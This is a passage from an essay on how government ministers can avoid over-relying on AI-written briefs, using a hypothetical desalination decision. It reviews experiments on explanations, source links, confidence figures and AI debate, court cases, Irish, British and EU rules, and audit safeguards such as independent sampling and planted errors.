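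Many studies of AI advice have already had people answer first. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made a prediction, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, read the AI's advice, picked out the features it had highlighted and then answered again. Twenty of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used a similar sequence. Much of the deference that researchers have measured therefore occurred after people had given their own answer.

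A minister who writes down a view may cling to it. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's sycophancy experiment did not, on average, cling to theirs. But they had stated their leanings by choosing privately between two options, while a minister's note may end up in a file that officials can read. The note should be left out of the request to the chatbot, since the chatbot in that experiment favoured the user's side. Users came away more confident in their decisions, even in tasks with no correct answer, which is another reason not to judge a tool by how sure ministers feel.

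Recording a view properly takes a few minutes, but a hurried official will type "minded to approve, subject to cost" in ten seconds, or use a compulsory 30-second wait to read the next submission.

### Explanations and the cost of checking

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right, even though explanations should help readers catch bad recommendations by exposing bad reasons. The car-price experiment with GPT-5.1 had a similar result.

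Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found the same pattern with LLM answers to difficult factual questions. Their 308 participants agreed with a correct answer 67% of the time when it came alone and 78% when it came with an explanation. For incorrect answers, agreement rose from 78% to 83%. Agreement with incorrect answers started higher because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Participants were also much less inclined to ask a follow-up question when they had an explanation, so explanations in a brief may discourage ministers from asking more.

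Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggest that explanations often fail because people weigh the effort of checking against the likely benefit. If reading the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will accept the answer without checking it. In five experiments with 731 people, a simulated AI suggested the way out of a maze. Explanations made no difference on easy mazes, but people accepted fewer wrong answers on harder ones, where following the explanation was much less work than solving the maze. They also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to follow or when a correct answer paid more.

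A maze has an obvious right answer, and a highlighted path is quick to check. Few paragraphs about water policy are like that, but parts of a brief can be. Suppose the desalination brief had split its £1.10 into 65p of fixed cost and 45p of running cost. If the plant runs at a fraction u of its capacity, the cost in pounds is:

cost per cubic metre = 0.65 / u + 0.45

Setting this equal to the reservoir's £1.60 gives u = 0.57, so the plant is cheaper than the reservoir only if it runs at more than about 57% of capacity. A minister who knows nothing about membranes can ask an engineer whether it will, and the engineer will answer that the plant will normally run at a third of capacity.

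A paragraph about the plant's competitive unit costs would take just as long to read and give her nothing to check. The department could require the brief to include the assumption behind every figure that might decide the matter, and to leave a blank where the software found no assumption. A hurried official may ignore the blank, but it at least makes the brief look unfinished. A fluent explanation makes that official more likely to agree.

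### Links that people open

Linking each claim to its source passage should make checking even easier. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding three links to an incorrect answer cut agreement with it from 78% to 68%. But when the answer also had an explanation, as nearly everything in a brief does, agreement was 77%, almost the same as the 78% with neither links nor an explanation.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link. When people did open one, they spent about twice as long on the question (2.1 minutes against 1.1). On questions where the LLM was wrong, they gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they didn't open a link. People chose whether to click, so the links may not explain all of the difference, and even those who clicked usually got these questions wrong. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible.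 The danger is that an official in a hurry may take the links as proof that somebody has checked the answer.

People seem much more willing to read evidence that appears on the same screen as the AI's verdict. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on a claim or do more research. Two source documents appeared in boxes beside the verdict, and participants clicked to reveal the text. Only three participants never opened a document, and 64% opened both for every claim. Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong.

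The tasks differed too much to compare those figures directly with Kim and colleagues', which look far worse. Warren and colleagues' participants could choose "more research" without having to do any, and they had up to five minutes for each claim. Every participant also had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents helped. Written explanations did make people less likely to look at all the evidence. Among people who got no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that got one.

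Easy access to the page cited for £1.10 wouldn't have exposed the missing condition. Participants in Warren and colleagues' experiment tended to trust passages with numbers in them, and that page has a very precise number. The software would need to show what else the file says about the plant's costs, including the passage two pages later. A reader who sees "£1.10 at full capacity" next to "a third of capacity in normal years" could then notice the contradiction. Kim and colleagues' results give some reason to expect that this would work. Agreement with wrong answers was 70% when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent, although only three of the twelve wrong explanations had such contradictions.

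Opening twenty links at about a minute each would take longer than most ministers will spend on a two-page brief. A minister who first writes down what would change her mind can open only the two or three links that bear on it.

### Stated uncertainty

A confidence figure takes almost no time to read, and a hurried official sees it without clicking on anything. It is useful only if it is accurate, but people respond to it even when it isn't. Warren and colleagues arranged their claims so that the AI was equally likely to be right whether its stated certainty was high or low. Participants still used its verdict 63% of the time when certainty was high and 47% when it was low. Explaining in words why the system was uncertain didn't measurably change how often people followed it, and some participants found the explanations confusing. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, a prompt that appeared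 when the AI was unsure made no clear difference either.

A further difficulty with briefings is that a model's confidence in its own sentence differs from the specialists' confidence in the fact. A model could be rightly certain that the file gives a cost of £1.10, but the minister needs to know how uncertain the engineers are about how often the plant will run. If the file contains a range, the brief should print it. Printing "£1.10 at full capacity, £2.40 at a third" takes less than a line and would probably have stopped the approval.

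### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller argues that forcing designs do not solve the main problem. They still center on the machine's recommendation, because they explain only the machine's choice. He would have the system give evidence for and against each option without recommending one. The person would suggest possibilities, and the system would help test them.

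Thao Le, Miller and colleagues tried this in *Towards the New XAI* (2024). People who received evidence for and against each possible answer made more accurate decisions, and relied less on the AI, than people who received a recommendation. They also rejected good advice slightly more often. The results are encouraging, but the team included the person who proposed the idea, and the tasks had correct answers.

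Evidence for and against the plant and the reservoir would have improved the desalination brief, which also made no recommendation. The leaking mains, though, would still appear only if somebody listed them as an option. Under Miller's proposal, the person can add an option, but a newcomer would have to think of it.

Leaving recommendations out of the brief would also fit poorly with British practice, in which a submission recommends a course of action. Ministers are entitled to know what their officials think, and a minister with forty submissions to read may ring the private office and ask. A sensible compromise would keep the officials' recommendation but put it on a separate page, after the evidence. A hurried minister would still turn to that page first, as many presumably do now, but would at least be deferring to people who can explain their advice.

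### Two briefs that disagree

A more adversarial design has one system argue for the plant and another against it. It draws on research into AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. They hoped that defending a falsehood would be harder than exposing one, so that a judge who couldn't find the flaw alone could recognise it once an opponent pointed it out.

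In the experiments most favourable to the idea, the judge, like a minister who hasn't read the file, can't see the source, but the debaters can. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023), people argued over questions about a long story. Judges who heard both sides were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% for judges who heard a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) used LLMs as the debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate.

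But the gain has not appeared in some other settings, including the one most like a pair of briefs. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues gave readers one written argument for each of two answers, with no replies. The arguments did not make readers more accurate, although excerpts people had chosen from the text did. A follow-up that added a round of counter-arguments also found no benefit. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues used weaker models as judges. The judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser throughout, but they were reliably more accurate with debate than with no adviser only when the debaters could read something the judge could not.

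These results suggest that a department should work on the quoted passages before the rhetoric. An advocate against the plant would still be useful for research, because a system told to attack the £1.10 is more likely to search for "capacity" than one told to summarise. This requires each side to search the file separately, since otherwise both briefs will have the same gaps.

All these experiments scored the judge against a known answer. Rahman and colleagues came a little closer to politics in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). People in their study judged claims about Covid-19 more accurately after two AI advisers had argued opposite sides than after consulting one. The public disputed those claims, but they still had answers researchers could look up. The question of whether the plant is worth the damage to the seabed has no such answer, so these results don't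 carry over directly. Researchers could measure something else, such as whether the official can afterwards state the best argument against her own decision, but that would test her understanding of the dispute, not whether she decided well.

Debate may even mislead on such questions. Two briefs of equal length make the case look evenly balanced when the evidence may favor one side nine to one. They also fix the subject in advance, so a debate over whether to build the plant can run for many rounds without either side mentioning pipes, unless the opponent thinks to argue that the shortfall will shrink.

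A second two-page brief takes about four more minutes to read. It will probably help most when the minister has time to check a disputed fact against the file. A minister without that time will pick the better-written brief, or the one that agrees with the party's manifesto.

### The desalination brief, redesigned

A department could combine the more promising devices into a sequence of five steps. The times below are guesses.

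| Step | Minutes | The £1.10 figure (commission) | The missing annex (omission) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minister records her first view and what would change it | 5 | Marks the cost as worth checking | Only if she thinks to ask about alternatives |
| She reads the case for and against, with linked passages | 20 | Likely to catch it if the links show the assumption | Unlikely to catch it |
| She sees a list of what the brief left out | 3 | May catch it | Likely to catch it |
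| She puts one question to a human specialist | 10 | Can catch it | Can catch it |
| She writes her reasons | 5 | Can catch it if an engineer reads them in time | Unlikely to catch it |

She can't form a first view from nothing, so an official first writes half a page stating what she must decide, who will pay and when the offer expires. She might then write, "Inclined to approve. Would change my mind if the water costs more than the reservoir's, or if we could close the gap without building anything." She can use the first condition to choose which link to open. The second is more valuable because it gives her a reason to notice that the brief contains nothing about other ways to close the gap.

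The second step builds the case against the plant from a separate search of the file. The official sees the full-capacity assumption and the engineers' forecast next to the £1.10 figure, or a blank if the assumption is missing. If both searches look for passages about desalination, the brief will still miss the leaks.

The third step can't rely on the model, which never received the annex. But the software has a record of every document in the file and of the passages it passed to the model, so it can print a plain list without using AI, with entries such as "Leakage from the mains, 14 pages, none used". None of the experiments above tested such a list, and most of the unused documents in a 300-page file will have been rightly left out, so she may skim past the one that matters. A private secretary, reading more slowly, would have a good chance of spotting it from its title. The list could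 also name the section on the plant's operating pattern, which would give the official a second chance to catch the cost error.

The question the official asks the specialist depends on what she has already found. "How often will the plant run?" exposes only the bad £1.10 figure, while "What else could close the shortfall?" exposes only the leaks. If she has found neither problem, the second question is better, because there are other chances to catch a bad figure before the contract is signed. Somebody who runs the existing network would be a better person to ask than an engineer who has spent two years designing the plant, because the engineer may not volunteer that mending pipes would make it unnecessary.

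Finally, the official explains her decision in two or three sentences in her own words. If she writes "I am approving the plant because its water is cheaper than the reservoir's", an engineer who reads this before Friday can see her mistake. If she asks a chatbot to write the reasons, the engineer won't be able to see what she has misunderstood.

The five steps take 43 minutes, compared with about four minutes to read the original two pages. Forty submissions would take almost 29 hours, so a private office could use the sequence only for the few decisions that are expensive or hard to reverse. Nobody has tested the five steps together, and adding steps may not add protection. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, participants who answered both sets of questions did no better than those who only looked for assumptions.

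A hurried minister would write a stock phrase for each of the first and last steps and leave the links unopened. The list and the question to a specialist are more likely to be used, because a private secretary can go through the list and book the call without her. But the list covers only documents that somebody put in the file. If the team that repairs the mains had never sent its annex, the minister would rely on the specialist to mention it.

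## Rules that keep a named person responsible

A minister who ignores the list and never calls the specialist can still sign the approval for the desalination plant. If the coastal town then takes her to court, the court's role is to establish whether she made the decision lawfully, not to weigh the merits of the plant (Court of Appeal, *Save Stonehenge v Secretary of State for Transport Press Summary*, 2024). What she read before signing can therefore matter a great deal.

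### What judges look for

Under English law, a minister must exercise a power herself or through someone with authority to use it. She must also consider whatever the law makes relevant and, in many cases, give reasons for her decision.

Since the *Carltona* case of 1943, courts have accepted that officials can exercise most of a minister's powers on the minister's behalf. Software is not an official, so it needs separate legal authority, such as the Social Security Act 1998, which allows computers to make benefit decisions. A minister can also hand over a decision unintentionally. In *Lavender* (1970), a housing minister refused a company permission to dig gravel from good farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because he had in effect let the agriculture minister decide. A minister who approved whatever an LLM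 recommended could be challenged on the same ground.

The desalination brief made no recommendation, so the town's lawyers would probably argue instead that the minister had overlooked something relevant. In a 2005 case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava, the Court of Appeal held that the law does not treat a minister as knowing everything her officials know. But it accepted that a brief can leave out a great deal. An omission makes the decision unlawful only if the missing fact was so important that the minister had to consider it.

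Changes of minister make such omissions more likely. In *Peko-Wallsend* (1986), a mining company had told earlier Australian ministers that a report on an Aboriginal land claim understated the harm to the company's interests. The department's brief to a new minister left this out, and the High Court ruled that he should have considered it.

The closest British parallel to the missing annex on leaks is *Save Stonehenge World Heritage Site Limited v Secretary of State for Transport* (2021), in which the High Court quashed the approval of a road tunnel near Stonehenge. According to Hutton, Grogan and colleagues, in *The Stonehenge Tunnel case*, the two grounds were the adequacy of the information before ministers and the consideration of alternatives. The case involved no AI, but a brief that omits the leaks could fail on both grounds, because the minister would lack the annex and would never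 consider repairs as an alternative. Winning such a case may not change the result, though. A minister approved the tunnel again, and in 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected a new challenge on all five issues, including the ministerial briefing.

English law imposes no general duty to give reasons for decisions, but many statutes require them. A minister who asks a chatbot to write her reasons may publish a well-written account of thinking she never did. She would find it hard to defend, and judges are wary of reasons officials give only after someone has sued.

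### Court cases involving AI

No British court appears to have quashed a minister's decision because the minister relied on an AI summary without reading the file behind it. The nearest ruling is American and concerns the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million in April 2025. Two staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had pasted grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asked whether each grant related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). One of them testified that he had not defined DEI for ChatGPT and did not know how it interpreted the term, according to IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants*.

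Federal judge McMahon (2026) ruled in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that the cancellations violated the Constitution and that the DOGE staff had no legal power to make them. The government had argued that ChatGPT's answers merely gave "context". The judge replied that the classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes", since officials had chosen the tool and written the question (Ascher, 2026, *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*).

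This ruling prevents officials from blaming the software, but it doesn't settle the case of a minister who has the power to decide and relies too heavily on a brief. The DOGE staff acted unlawfully partly because Congress had given them no authority over grants. The agency's chair, who had that authority, normally accepted an expert council's recommendations more than 90% of the time. McMahon described this practice without criticising it, and Congress had required the chair to receive the council's advice. A high rate of agreement with advice is therefore weak evidence that a decision is unlawful.

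Courts have also dealt with false citations in official decisions. LiveLaw's *AI-Generated Case Laws In Tax Order* (2026) reports that the Gujarat High Court in India quashed a tax officer's order that relied on AI-generated judgments. Rowe's *CPS caught citing ‘non-existent’ cases after lawyer uses AI, judge says* reports that the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) in England cited two non-existent cases in an extradition dispute. The CPS accepted that AI had probably produced them but blamed the reviewing lawyer's failure to check. It reviewed 78 other cases linked to the lawyer and concluded that the risk of a repeat was low.

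In April 2026 a senior Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) prosecutor decided to continue prosecuting a boy for something he allegedly did at 11. Her written record cited a nonexistent appeal ruling three times. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026), the Guardian understands that the ruling came from an AI answer to an internet search, though the court's judgment doesn't mention AI. The prosecutor later said she had meant a different case. The judges called this "unsatisfactory" but held that it made no difference to the boy's challenge. The CPS had a policy of human checks and could name the person responsible for the decision, yet the false case stayed in the record until the boy's lawyers looked it up.

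### Irish and British rules

Irish departments mostly try to control which documents AI can write. The Irish Times compared the answers ministers gave to parliamentary questions from Ged Nash, a Labour politician. Staff at the finance department cannot use AI to generate memos for the government, ministerial speeches or parliamentary answers, but can use it as an aid. The transport department bars it from parliamentary answers but lets it write first drafts of some official documents, which staff must then review, edit and approve. The enterprise department lets staff use AI for first drafts and for "supporting decision making". The children's department requires staff to disclose AI-generated content.

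These rules govern who writes the text, which is easier to define than who chose the facts. The public expenditure department has given all its staff Copilot Chat and lets them use it for initial background research, but not to generate material for memos to the government. An official could follow this rule by researching with Copilot and writing every word of the memo themselves, but if the research missed the leaks, the memo would miss them too. Departments that forbid AI for policy documents altogether, such as agriculture, avoid more of this risk but lose the help with long files.

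British guidance relies more on how officials use the tools. The government's AI Playbook, first published in February 2025, lists ten principles, including "meaningful human control at the right stage". Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), an opinion by three barristers, treats the Playbook as a standard outsiders can use to judge departments. But Open Rights Group says the Home Office confirmed, in reply to a parliamentary question, that it did not follow the Playbook's principles for its asylum tools. According to Cloisters' *Home Office use of AI in asylum decisions may be unlawful*, the barristers concluded that parts of the Home Office's practice, including its failure to tell applicants about the AI, are probably unlawful. A campaign group commissioned the opinion, and no court appears to have tested it.

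Departments must also publish records of certain algorithms under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which broadly covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions that affect people. Whether it covers a minister's briefing tool therefore depends on how much influence the department says the tool has. Open Rights Group reports that neither asylum tool has a published record. The trade department's record for Redbox appeared in October 2025, more than six months after the trial it describes was due to end.

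That entry also shows how much of the checking a department can leave to the reader. The Department for Business and Trade states that "human experts" evaluate Redbox's outputs using their knowledge of the subject, which a rotating official may not have. To prevent over-reliance, the department gave users guidelines on the tool's limits. Nobody outside the department has to confirm that such guidelines work. The Government Digital Service has an advisory panel on responsible AI, but its chair writes in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (Tennison, 2026) that the panel "cannot provide assurance" about whether public bodies are acting responsibly.

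### The EU's high-risk list

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them (which the Act calls "automation bias"), and disregard or override their output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

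Awareness offers modest protection, since the pilots who shut down a healthy engine could explain afterwards why they shouldn't have. The duties are also not yet in force for most systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a law that took effect in July postponed them to December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

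A general briefing tool for ministers probably falls outside the high-risk list. Annex III covers AI that helps authorities assess asylum applications or decide who qualifies for benefits, and AI that helps judges research facts and law. It has no equivalent entry for ministers. Water supply is on the list, but only for the safety components of systems that run it, so a summary about whether to build a plant would not be covered.

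The Act exempts even a listed use from the duties if the system performs only a preparatory task, does not materially influence the decision and does not profile people. The supplier of an asylum summariser could claim this exemption on the grounds that a caseworker makes the decision. The critics argue that preparing the facts does influence the decision, so regulators would have to settle that dispute before they knew which duties applied. The Act does not bind the British government in any case.

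### Decisions made solely by machine

Data protection law also limits automated decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Under European regulators' guidance, a token human check doesn't exempt a decision from this rule. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, and must consider all the relevant data. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 uses a similar test of "meaningful human involvement", but allows more automated decisions than before if people can contest them and ask for a person to intervene.

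In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the bank that formally decides on the loan "draws strongly" on it. This comes close to recognising de facto delegation in law. An asylum summary is less like a decision than a credit score is, because it doesn't point to a particular answer, but a lawyer could try the same argument when a caseworker has read only the summary.

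These rules would not cover the minister deciding on the desalination plant, because they protect people from decisions about them as individuals. The plant could raise water bills for a whole region, and nobody would have a right to human review under the GDPR. Both the AI Act and data protection law are therefore stricter about a clerk's decision on one benefit claim than about a minister's decision that affects thousands of people. Parliament and the courts are supposed to control ministers instead, but both depend on somebody noticing what the brief left out.

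### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, an American researcher, challenged the whole approach in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and found that they used human oversight in three ways. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some stressed that officials could depart from the algorithm's advice, and others required human involvement to be "meaningful".

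Green argues that these policies ask people to tell reliably when an algorithm is wrong, which the evidence suggests they mostly can't do. He adds that the policies also do harm by letting a department adopt a flawed system, reassure the public that a person makes the final decision, and then blame that person when something goes wrong. The CPS's explanation in the extradition case fits this pattern. The CPS called the AI the "immediate source" of the error and a person's failure to check the "operative cause". That may well be accurate, but it directs attention to one lawyer instead of to the process that relied on that lawyer's check.

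He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one for that decision at all and show with evidence that its planned oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and a democratic body would have to approve it. If the evidence showed that human reviewers could not catch the system's mistakes, the agency could no longer offer their review as the safeguard.

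One objection to Green's demand is that it sets a higher standard for machines than for people. No department has ever had to prove that a minister can spot errors in a civil servant's submission. The objection is fair, but the demand is still reasonable if the test is comparative. A department would need to show that officials with the tool make decisions at least as well as officials with the usual paperwork, and it could use old files for the trial.

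Testing may be difficult, however. Tennison reports that public bodies find LLM outputs hard to evaluate even when the model works from authoritative documents, especially if they have no set of good answers for comparison. A long approval process might also drive officials back to using ChatGPT on their own phones without oversight.

Green's evidence also comes mainly from algorithms that produce scores and predictions. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people who know a task better than the AI can make good overseers. This weakens the claim that oversight fails in general. It also gives more reason to demand evidence, because a department can't assume that a new minister will check a brief as well as a water engineer would.

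Perhaps the deepest objection is that catching errors is only one purpose of putting a minister in charge. Parliament can question her, voters can remove her party, and she can weigh the seabed against the water supply in line with what she promised them, even if she isn't good at detecting mistakes. But she can't properly answer for a choice if she never knew about the alternative. Green's requirement to test oversight seems reasonable for any briefing tool used on major decisions. Democratic approval of each tool makes more sense for systems that decide benefit claims than for software that summarises files.

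### From principles to safeguards

The CRAFT principles, which Fourie and colleagues set out in July 2026, centre on human responsibility. Control means choosing what the LLM does and remaining able to work without it. Rigour means treating its output as unverified until somebody has checked it against the original sources. Accountability requires a specific person to answer for each decision the LLM contributed to. Fairness means finding out who or what the LLM has under-represented, and transparency means disclosing that the LLM was used.

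Fourie and colleagues write that accountability is possible only where control and rigour are already in place, so naming someone as responsible for an unchecked brief would not satisfy the principles. But they haven't tested whether departments that follow the principles make fewer mistakes, and rigour requires the kind of checking that Green doubts people can do. A department would need other measures to find out whether its checks work.

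**Independent sampling.** Somebody outside the team that runs the tool can compare randomly chosen briefs with their files. To find omissions, this person should list the points in the file that could change the decision, and only then read the brief. If 300 random briefs contain no serious fault, the department can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all its briefs contain one, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05. If checking a 300-page file takes ten hours, the 300 checks would take 3,000 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work for one person. The Home Office's asylum checks show that sampling can reveal a high failure rate, but Open Rights Group says the Home Office plans no independent audit.

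Planting errors in briefs shows how often reviewers notice mistakes, which sampling the tool's output for failures does not measure. Suppose testers plant 20 errors in a set of briefs, and reviewers find 12 of them along with six real ones. The reviewers caught 60% of the planted errors, so the briefs probably contained about 6 / 0.6 = 10 real errors, of which the reviewers missed about four. This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. With only 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

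Airports already insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans to test screeners, which may also keep them alert. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Nobody seems to have tested planting errors in ministerial briefs. Testers would have to use closed cases or reveal each error before the brief moved on. Some of the planted errors should be missing annexes.

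**Records of prompts and outputs.** The DOGE case is good evidence for keeping records, because the judge could see from the prompt exactly which criterion officials had used. The Department for Business and Trade stored a copy of every interaction with Redbox and gave access only to staff with permission and a valid reason. For a briefing tool, the log should also include the passages the software retrieved. Otherwise an investigator could see that the brief omitted the leaks but not why. A log can't show what the minister read or thought, and officials who expect it to be published may switch to their own phones.

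**Disclosure on the brief.** A disclosure can specify how AI was used. The British tax judge Christopher McNall wrote in a ruling that he had used AI to summarise documents, had checked the summaries and had done no legal research with it, according to Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling*. "I am the decision-maker, and I am responsible for this material," he added. Fourie and colleagues recommend more detailed disclosure as an LLM's role moves from improving the language to contributing to the substance.

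A bare label such as "prepared with AI" would give the minister very little information. The label "reviewed by an official" might even do harm, because people in several experiments put more trust in advice that somebody had supposedly tested. The brief would be more useful if it named the official who had compared it with the file and stated which parts that person had read.

A specialist's right to object is worth little if others can ignore the objection. In the American grants case, the agency's acting chairman thought a Holocaust anthology flagged by ChatGPT was neither DEI-related nor wasteful. DOGE cancelled its grant anyway, according to IBTimes UK. British departments have a stronger procedure for spending. If a department's most senior official thinks a proposal is poor value for money, they must ask the minister for a written direction before going ahead. A similar rule could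 require a minister to reply in writing when a named engineer objects that a brief has left out something important. There is no direct evidence that this would improve AI briefings, but it would bring the objection to the minister's attention and create a record that the minister had seen it.

**Tighter limits as the stakes rise.** The Irish Times reports that Ireland's health department bars generative AI from official work unless staff have an approved business case and have assessed the risks. Norton Rose Fulbright points out that Judge McNall chose a dispute he could decide from written submissions, without judging anyone's honesty. A department could likewise allow unchecked summaries for background reading, require a named checker for submissions, and insist that a specialist do a full reading before any decision that is expensive or hard to reverse. Officials would need to classify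 the decision before the LLM writes the brief, because a brief that leaves out the leaks also makes the decision look easier than it is.
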